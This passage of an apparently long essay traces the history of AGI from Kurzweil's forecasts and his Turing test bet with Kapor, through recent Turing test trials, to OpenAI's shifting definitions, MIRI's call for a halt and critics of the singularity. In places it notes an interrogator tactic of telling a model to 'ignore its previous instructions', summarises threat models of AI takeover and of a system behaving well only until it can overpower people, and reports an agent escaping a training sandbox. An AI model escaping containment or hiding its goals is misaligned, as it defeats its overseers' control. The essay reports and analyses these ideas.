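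AI companies made up for this by spending far more than $1,000 on each system. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. By Kurzweil's figure, a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years. Machines that could converse well therefore arrived at roughly the scale of computation his figure implied. This is some evidence for his view that hardware was a large part of the problem, but estimates of the brain's computation are too uncertain for the close match to mean much.

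Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, but nobody has reverse-engineered one and run the result as a program. In 2024, neuroscientists finished a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The developers of large language models instead took from neuroscience the loose idea of a network of simple connected units. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design that came out of machine translation work at Google in 2017.

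Another of Kurzweil's arguments about software has held up better. He pointed out that the human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it is repetitive. The initial design of a baby's brain has to fit into that, so an adult's knowledge must come mostly from learning. A genome needs a living cell to interpret it, so a short genome doesn't make the brain easy to copy. But language models have shown that he was right that a fairly compact design, plus a great deal of learning, could produce an intelligent system.

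If AI reaches the human level in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of cheap computation, but wrong to expect the software to come from brain scanning. His forecast would deserve less credit because he could not have known in 2005 that another route would open in time.

### McDermott's criticism and Goertzel's answer

McDermott, who had called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was narrow, reviewed the book's case for AI in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006. He thought machines could be intelligent, but that Kurzweil hadn't shown this would happen soon. Projections for chips and scanners describe the tools researchers will have, but not when somebody will understand how a mind works. Even with a complete scan of a brain, researchers would still have to work that out.

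Goertzel answered in the same journal the following year. He conceded that Kurzweil had not proved his dates, but thought AI within a few decades was likely enough for researchers to take seriously. He also considered reverse-engineering the brain only one possible route to AI. He thought people might build it sooner by designing a mind that did not copy the brain, as he was trying to do with Novamente.

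McDermott was right about Kurzweil's argument, since the understanding it relied on did not arrive when Kurzweil predicted. Goertzel was right that a failure of brain science would not hold up AI, although the AI that advanced without it did not use his design. Neither considered how far developers might get without understanding their own systems. McDermott assumed in his objection that someone would need that understanding, but the people who train language models can't explain most of what happens inside them.

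### The rules of the bet

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first bet registered with Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets. According to the register's entry, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the stake is $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

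Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men had to supply them. The rules are in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name somebody for it, and those two members choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, people whom the judges do not know and who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent life stories. The computer must then pass two tests:

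- **Verdict:** each judge calls each candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
- **Ranking:** each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
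| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer beats Ben and Clara, so it passes the ranking test. If the first and third judges also call it human, it passes the trial. The ranking catches a machine that is called human only because the judges are generous. A judge who suspects the computer but isn't sure might call all four candidates human, but would still have to rank one of them last.

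Even a perfect imitator could easily fail the ranking test. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and ranked all four at random, the computer would pass 9 times in 16, or about 56 per cent of the time. A session includes at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, which leaves that decision largely to the committee.

The committee might also have trouble finding people who qualify. The rules define a "Human" as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". In 2002 this excluded anyone who consulted a machine during the interviews, but read literally, it would now exclude most office workers. Kurzweil and Kapor can change a rule that proves unworkable, and they will probably need to change this one.

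### Kapor's case against

Kapor argued that people learn mainly by having bodies and living among others, and that reading adds to this. Much of what they know about pain, hunger, embarrassment or carrying a full cup across a room is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A machine cannot learn from books what nobody has written down. Such a machine might know many facts, but Kapor expected a skilled judge to expose it by asking about things it had never experienced. Kurzweil answered that a machine could have a body, either robotic or simulated in a virtual world.

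Language models turned out to be a direct test of Kapor's argument. Even the early ones, which had learned almost entirely from text, wrote about bodily experience fairly well.

### A language model passes in five minutes

For years, claims that a machine had passed the test were weak. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. The boy's supposed age and imperfect English excused most of the chatbot's odd answers. Kurzweil did not claim to have won his wager. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he was unimpressed, posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

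The first convincing pass of the Turing test came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, who released their results in March 2025 and later published them as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to decide which was the person. Random guessing would identify the machine as the person half the time.

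The models did much better when the researchers told them to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, together with some facts about the game and recent news.

| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
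| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators were not just guessing. The interrogators usually spotted it, but nearly a quarter of the time they judged it to be the human instead of the real person, in some cases because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

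A machine can score 50 per cent because interrogators cannot tell it from a person or because they are careless. GPT-4.5's result is stronger because interrogators chose it as the human well over half the time, so they were noticing something and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Strictly speaking, a machine that is judged human more often than a real person is distinguishable from one. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and that one of two human contestants might easily seem more human than the other.

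The persona affects what a pass shows about intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without it, but passed only when the instructions changed its manner. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could act like people when told how, but were less able to work out how on their own.

The interrogators' questions are further evidence of this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Questions about the weather or human experiences, which Kapor would have recommended, were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

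Kurzweil thought that a machine would need the whole range of human intelligence to pass the Turing test. These games did not test that range, because most interrogators no longer regarded knowledge and reasoning as signs of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950 the two were hard to tell apart, because a lack of intelligence was the main thing that would have revealed a machine.

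### Longer trials

Five minutes is a short time to tell a person from a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another trial in which 205 online workers had to talk for a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The extra time helped them identify ELIZA but not, to any noticeable degree, the language models.

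The longest games so far took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail, because it had been trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They also had the model write its own persona, so that the researchers' skill at writing instructions would not decide the result. Judges could take as long as they liked, and the 36 games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

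Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written an answer. They gave this reason in 23 exchanges and were right in only two. In one exchange, the respondents were asked what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered in loose spoken Finnish with a comma missing, and the other gave tidier advice that included buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first because of its style.

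The games involved less questioning than their length suggests. The judges asked about five questions each, because every participant was answering somebody else's questions at the same time. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small trial like this one. With 36 games, a result like theirs is compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time over a longer series.

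Not every trial has ended in a pass. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, followed Turing's description more closely and set no time limit. In 37 games, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. The result shows that unhurried judges could catch a model that was among the best of its time, but not how the models of 2026 would do.

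Spoken conversation has also been harder. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of conversations with nine speech-to-speech systems, and none of the systems passed the Turing test. Kurzweil can win without a speech system passing, because the bet covers only text.

### How far these trials are from the bet

| | Jones and Bergen, longer trial | Segersven and Henttonen | The bet |
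|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Paid online workers | Volunteers from a university's list | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Candidates | One human, one machine | One human, one machine | Three humans, one machine |
| Time | 15 minutes for both together | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Two hours for each candidate |
| To pass | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Two of three judges fooled, and a high enough ranking |

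The largest difference is time. In the fifteen-minute games, the interrogator and the two witnesses exchanged about 44 messages in total. At the same pace, a judge in the bet would exchange about 350 with each candidate. A machine that invents a life story would have to keep its names, dates and opinions consistent throughout, and a judge could ask after ninety minutes about something it had mentioned in passing. Current models can process a text of that length at once, so this may not be hard for them, but nobody has published a trial that tests this.

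The choice of judges may matter more. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats and notices nothing odd, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for the particular things that machines get wrong. Nearly all interrogators of language models so far have been amateurs with little at stake. The committee can appoint experts, and Kapor's representative will presumably want to. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models did no better than others, but they did not recruit specialists or let anyone practise, and they list both among the tests still to be done.

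Specialists in other subjects might also make good judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier trial with rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This is the best evidence so far for Kapor's argument. A judge who climbs, or nurses, or has raised twins could spend two hours asking about the kind of knowledge that Kapor thought nobody writes down.

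As of December 2026 the bet is still open, and there is no public record of an official session. Under the rules in KurzweilAI, Kurzweil could ask for one before 2029 if he raised the money. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), gave a computer an 85 per cent chance of passing under the terms of the bet. A few months earlier, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had put his chances at 60 per cent. Kurzweil seems more likely to win, since models already pass easier versions of the test and he has three more years of progress. But Kapor could still win if strict judges are chosen or the computer ranks poorly by chance.

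### The Chinese room

The wager's outcome would not have settled for Searle whether a computer can understand language. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it tells him to, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks. He concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, however convincing the answers are.

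The most common objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, but he still would not know what any of the symbols meant. His critics answer that a second mind that understands Chinese might be running in the man's head without his knowing. Searle found this absurd, but its strangeness doesn't show that it is false.

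Searle applied the argument to Kurzweil's claims in 1999, when he reviewed Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the *New York Review of Books*. Kurzweil had forecast that machines would become conscious as their power grew. Searle imagined a man in the room who didn't know chess and was given symbols that, unknown to him, stood for positions on a board. The man could follow Deep Blue's program and beat Kasparov without knowing he was playing a game. Searle had argued in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, and he now concluded that faster computers would likewise simulate thinking better without bringing anyone closer to a machine that thinks.

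In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil agreed that the man does not understand Chinese but replied, much as McDermott had argued about Deep Blue, that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain does either. If a system can't understand because its parts merely follow rules, he argued, then people can't understand anything. Searle answered that brains produce minds through their particular biology, as stomachs produce digestion, and that a program lacks that biology. But he could not identify which biological property produces minds, so he could not show that a computer lacks it.

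Kurzweil also complained that the story misleads people about scale. Readers picture a man with a thick book, but a program that could hold a conversation would be vastly larger. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the trials in San Diego, does about 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. A man doing one operation a second would take about 26,000 years to produce the first of these. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a system would understand. Searle could fairly reply that adding more steps of the same kind does not explain how understanding would arise.

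Kurzweil conceded that no objective test can establish whether something is conscious. He expected people to accept machines as conscious once the machines were persuasive enough, and called his own belief that they would be conscious a leap of faith. Neither his definition of strong AI nor the bet depends on that belief. The judges in the bet only have to decide which of four strangers is the machine.

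## From a movement's goal to a company's target, 2006 to 2026

When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, the people trying to build a machine with general intelligence worked mostly in a few small companies and one charity. By 2026, building one was the stated purpose of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several of their rivals. Some of the early money and introductions came through the Singularity Institute's conferences. The definition of general intelligence changed from what a mind can learn to what work a machine can do better than people, and for several years a contract worth billions of dollars depended on that definition.

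### The Singularity Summits

The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for it and gave the institute more than a million dollars over the following years. The summits continued annually until 2012.

Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, noticed that speakers at the 2007 summit in San Francisco had quite different ideas of intelligence. Yudkowsky showed a picture of a brain beside things people have invented, and treated intelligence as whatever had made the inventions possible. He also begged the audience, "for the love of cute kittens", to define "singularity" if they were going to use the word. Corwin thought it more important to define intelligence, because people can't sensibly discuss an intelligence explosion without knowing what "intelligence" means.

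Barney Pell, an entrepreneur whose doctoral research was on programs that could play unfamiliar games, offered a mark of progress rather than a definition. He suggested that a machine would be well on the way to true AGI when it could do the kinds of job that employers give to high-school students. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, had made a more systematic proposal in 2005 to score machines by the proportion of ordinary human jobs they could do acceptably. Jobs are easier to check than "complex goals in complex environments", since a shopkeeper can see whether the shelves are full. But Pell's choice of jobs looks odd now, because teenagers wait at tables, mind children and stack shelves, and AI became useful to programmers and lawyers well before a robot could do a teenager's job in a café.

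Sam Adams, an engineer at IBM, wanted a machine that would grow up. No computer had the common sense of a six-year-old, he said, and the only known route to human-level intelligence was the one people take themselves. His project, Joshua Blue, was supposed to learn in many domains, as a child does between birth and about three. Adams wanted it to have two apparent faults:

- **Superstition:** it would record coincidences before it understood them. Someone who presses a button just as a light comes on can't know whether the button caused it, but the suspicion gives him something to test.
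- **Forgetfulness:** it would drop connections that turned out to be useless, as a growing brain does.

IBM had put the project on hold until better hardware and virtual worlds were available.

Pell's standard does not depend on how the machine got its abilities. A company could meet it by building one robot for shelves, another for tables and a third for babysitting, none of which Adams or Voss would call general. OpenAI's definition, eleven years later, could be met the same way.

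Pell also said that few companies were trying to build general intelligence because narrow AI brought in money and a firm that sold one product might never need anything else. He thought general intelligence could still become "essential to product value" in games, military robots and conversation with computers. His own company, Powerset, was building a search engine that he hoped would read and understand every sentence on the web. Microsoft bought Powerset the following year.

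### DeepMind's first investor

The institute may have influenced AI most by helping DeepMind find an investor. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Legg and Hassabis at Thiel's house in San Francisco in 2010. The two researchers had come to speak at that year's summit. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, has recalled choosing to talk to Thiel about chess instead of making a pitch. Thiel's investment firm soon put money into DeepMind, their new company, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

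Legg brought his definition of intelligence to DeepMind. The company first attracted wide attention with a learning algorithm that could master dozens of Atari video games, a small version of the "wide range of environments" in his definition.

Google's purchase alarmed other people who expected AGI. In May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the businessman Elon Musk. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December, and Thiel was again among the backers.

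Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who was by then demanding that everyone stop building AGI, but Metz's account supports the claim about DeepMind.

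### Singularity University and the institute's new name

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, set up Singularity University at a NASA research park in California in 2008. Despite its name, it ran short courses in which entrepreneurs and executives learned about technologies that its teachers expected to improve exponentially, including solar power, genetics and robotics. The courses reflected the definition of the singularity as accelerating change, which doesn't require a true AI.

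Two organisations now had confusingly similar names. Singularity University taught businesspeople about rapid progress, while the Singularity Institute worried that a superintelligence might kill people. In December 2012, the institute sold its name, web domain and summit to the university, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The word "singularity" now belonged to the organisation whose work depended less on true AI, and people who wanted to build true AI increasingly called it AGI.

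### The economic definition

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This became the best-known definition of the term. Gubrud's 1997 definition is the closest of the earlier ones, since he was also concerned with machines that could replace people at work. Goertzel, Wang and Voss had each tried to define an ability that a mind has, whereas OpenAI defined AGI by the work a machine gets done.

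The charter improves on the older definitions in one respect. Goertzel and Pennachin's contributors never specified how broad a machine's abilities had to be, while the charter's "most" at least requires a majority. "Outperform" also sets the standard above the human level, and "highly autonomous" rules out a program that needs a person to approve every step.

It is less clear whether "most" refers to jobs or to pay. Suppose a town has 60 workers in physical jobs, such as nursing and plumbing, who earn £25,000 each, and 40 in office jobs, who earn £60,000 each. A machine that beats people at all the office work but can't do the physical work outperforms them in 40 per cent of the jobs, which account for 62 per cent of the wages. It is AGI only if "most" refers to pay.

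A further difficulty is that a task is no longer worth much once a machine can do it for pennies, so the machine's share of valuable work can shrink as it improves. The market then discounts tasks that machines can do, much as critics do in the AI effect. Adding up columns of figures, for example, was a paid occupation in 1900, but hardly anybody would count it as valuable work today.

The charter doesn't require learning, which Voss had considered essential. A travel agent who loses her job can retrain as a carer, but a machine that did all of today's work would qualify even if it could never learn a new trade. Because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, thousands of specialised programs might also satisfy it together. Szabo predicted such an economy, in which nobody needs a general machine. Unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, doesn't count.

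These gaps matter less for the charter's purpose, which is to commit OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone. If machines take over most paid work, society will have much the same problem whether one program does that work or ten thousand do.

OpenAI has not kept to its charter's definition. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A system that gave superb scientific advice but never acted on its own might meet this standard and fail the charter's. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) used the term AGI only twice and promised to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. That phrase is close to the singularitarians' "true AI" and no better defined. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presents Altman's document as a turn from AGI towards the question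 of who holds power.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The vague definition of AGI became a potential contractual problem in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to license Microsoft only some "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI if OpenAI achieved it. This was meant to prevent a single shareholder from owning something that OpenAI had promised to humanity. OpenAI later explained that its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's claim on future technology by declaring that it had done so, even though nobody knew how to measure whether the definition had been met.

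In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on the confidential 2023 agreement. According to that report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

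This definition made commercial sense, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to repay it in full. But it does not work as a definition of general intelligence. A narrow program that was extremely good at finding new drugs might earn $100 billion and count as AGI, while a machine that could do any job might never earn that much if five competitors sold equally good machines at cost.

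The companies replaced this arrangement in stages:

| Date | How the parties would establish that AGI existed | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides | It gets no rights to the AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | It gets no rights to the AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It loses exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
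| April 2026 | The published terms contain no test | Nothing |

The 2025 agreement made AGI matter much less. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power, which engineers can check. Microsoft did not announce who would sit on the panel or how its members would recognise AGI.

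In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, they appear to have dropped both. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the AGI clause. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal as fact.

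Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake and could pay for the best advice. They tried relying on one party's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts, but eventually chose to use dates instead.

### MIRI's call for a halt

The institute that once planned to build a seed AI as fast as possible now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had made policy and public communication its priorities. It called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

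1. Companies train AI systems rather than designing them in detail. Nobody writes a system's goals into it, and nobody can read them reliably in its billions of weights.
2. Many different goals can produce the behaviour that training rewards, so the system will probably end up with goals its developers did not intend. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, for instance, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
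3. A superintelligence would pursue its goals much more effectively than people could resist. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, including those that people need to stay alive.
4. Developers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

Critics most often dispute the second step. They point out that language models learn from human writing, understand subtle instructions, and usually do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, a distinction Yudkowsky had drawn in 2001. Good behaviour in a system that people can still switch off is weak evidence of how a system they can't switch off would behave, but this also means that no experiment on present systems could count for much against their argument.

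The fourth step depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves gradually, weaker systems may fail in similar ways first, giving developers time to correct their methods. If it improves suddenly, or if a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise, the early failures may be of little help in predicting the fatal one.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This would work only if the United States and China both agreed to it and could detect violations. They would also have to give up whatever medicines and inventions the forbidden systems might have produced.

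MIRI mostly avoids the term AGI and uses "superintelligence" or "smarter-than-human AI" instead. These terms suit its argument better, because steps 3 and 4 depend on whether a machine could defeat humanity. A system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and still be far from able to do that.

### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel has kept trying to build AGI. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a network on which AI programs from different developers can buy and sell services without one company controlling them. The network has supported his work on OpenCog Hyperon. He thinks language models can be useful parts of an AGI system but does not expect them to become AGI by themselves. In 2024 he suggested that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years and might improve itself to superintelligence soon afterwards.

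He shares MIRI's belief in an intelligence explosion but, unlike MIRI, would rather have many people build AGI in the open than have a government or a large company control it. Decentralisation answers the worry about concentrated power, but if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, it makes matters worse, because nobody can switch off a network that has no owner.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman has kept to the movement's vocabulary more closely than its institute has. He opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was already past the event horizon. He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be", as quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*.

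Altman expected agents that could do real mental work in 2025, systems that could find new insights in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the physical world in 2027. He said AI was already helping AI researchers, and he called this a "larval" form of self-improvement. He predicted that each new wonder would soon become routine, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

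In 2007 Yudkowsky complained about people who mixed the three schools of the singularity, and Altman's essay mixes all three. "Event horizon" is Vinge's term for the point beyond which nobody can predict events, yet Altman used it just before a list of predictions. He also used "takeoff," which belongs to the intelligence explosion school, and described a smooth curve that feels manageable at every point, which is Kurzweil's accelerating change.

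By late 2026 he sounded less relaxed. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and each company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

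They favoured perplexity as a measure of capability. It scores how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If the probabilities for three words were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

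Constantin quotes OpenAI's description of perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", an idea that has something in common with Hutter's view that prediction is central to intelligence. But perplexity is an awkward way to compare machines with people. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested both at predicting the next word in 2022, people did worse than even quite small language models, which were plainly not superintelligent. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need some other measurement to compare the two. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not propose where to put it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

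*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes an interview a week later in which Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". This is hard to reconcile with having passed the event horizon eighteen months earlier, unless he meant two different events. He also said that he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if companies "push the button" on full self-improvement, and that its speed and extent would have to be limited. He called himself a natural accelerationist and admitted that he found this conclusion hard to accept. Altman, who heads the company closest to the movement's original goal, no longer thinks that faster is simply better, but he has not adopted MIRI's position, since he wants to keep building more capable AI under agreed limits.

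### Is the singularity a religious idea?

The science journalist John Horgan made the best-known version of this charge in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the joke that it was the rapture for nerds, a reference to the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He found the longing behind it easy to understand, but wanted scientists to work on the world's actual problems.

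Horgan also pointed out that researchers did not know the neural code, the rules by which brain cells' activity becomes perceptions, memories and decisions. He doubted that they would find it soon and thought it might differ from person to person, so he did not expect copies of human minds or machines based on them.

He was right to doubt brain science, but language models did not depend on it.

The religious comparison fits some singularitarians much better than others. Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Kurzweil traces a law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang, calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and expects intelligence to spread until it fills the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But Good's argument is about machines that design machines, and someone can accept it without thinking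 that the universe has a purpose. Yudkowsky also excluded supernatural causes in his principle of Ultratechnology.

The movement's resemblance to religion proves little about whether its predictions are true. People prayed for infections to be cured long before penicillin could cure them. But the resemblance is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, since people who badly want rescue from death are likely to accept weak arguments that it is coming. This suspicion applies less easily to Yudkowsky's later predictions of catastrophe, although religions have predicted many catastrophes too.

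### A machine without a specification

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, gave a more political account. Gebru is a computer scientist who formerly worked on AI ethics at Google, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movement's circle. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies motivate much of the race to build AGI and that they descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the promised utopia reflects the values of a small and wealthy group, and pursuing it harms people now through exploited labour, stolen data and concentrated power.

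The history in this section partly supports them, since the same few donors, mailing lists and conferences connect the Extropians, the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. But the bundle groups people racing to build AGI with people who want to make it illegal. Many engineers at AI companies hold none of the seven views and just like the work or the salary. Objectionable origins also wouldn't make the goal impossible or wrong, just as astronomy isn't discredited by its historical ties to astrology.

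Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where the goal of AGI came from. Before engineers can test whether something is safe, they need to know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it. A lift's maker can state that it carries eight people or 630 kilograms, then test it with a heavier load. A system meant to do anything for anyone has no such specification, so testers can't tell when they have finished. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe, and that developers should make systems with well-defined purposes.

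One reply is that society already relies on general-purpose things it can't test completely. Nobody has tried every program a laptop could run, and an employer who hires a graduate has seen only a few exam results and an interview. In both cases people limit the possible damage, with passwords, supervision and the power to dismiss. But employers have long experience with people, and a graduate works at human speed. Limits are also harder to enforce on an AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Gebru and Torres would expect such failures, which are evidence that a general system is harder to contain than the comparison with a laptop implies.

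Gebru and Torres give nearly the same practical advice as MIRI, but for opposite reasons. They consider superintelligence a distraction from present harms, while Yudkowsky considers it the main danger, yet neither side wants anybody to build AGI.

### Does believing in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, examine why people are so sure AGI is coming, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They distinguish "strong transformationalists", such as Kurzweil, who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it only likely. They argue that both groups rely on assumptions about history that no computer scientist can verify, such as that past technological trends will continue. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation from coal production and expected progress to become practically vertical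 by 2025 at the latest.

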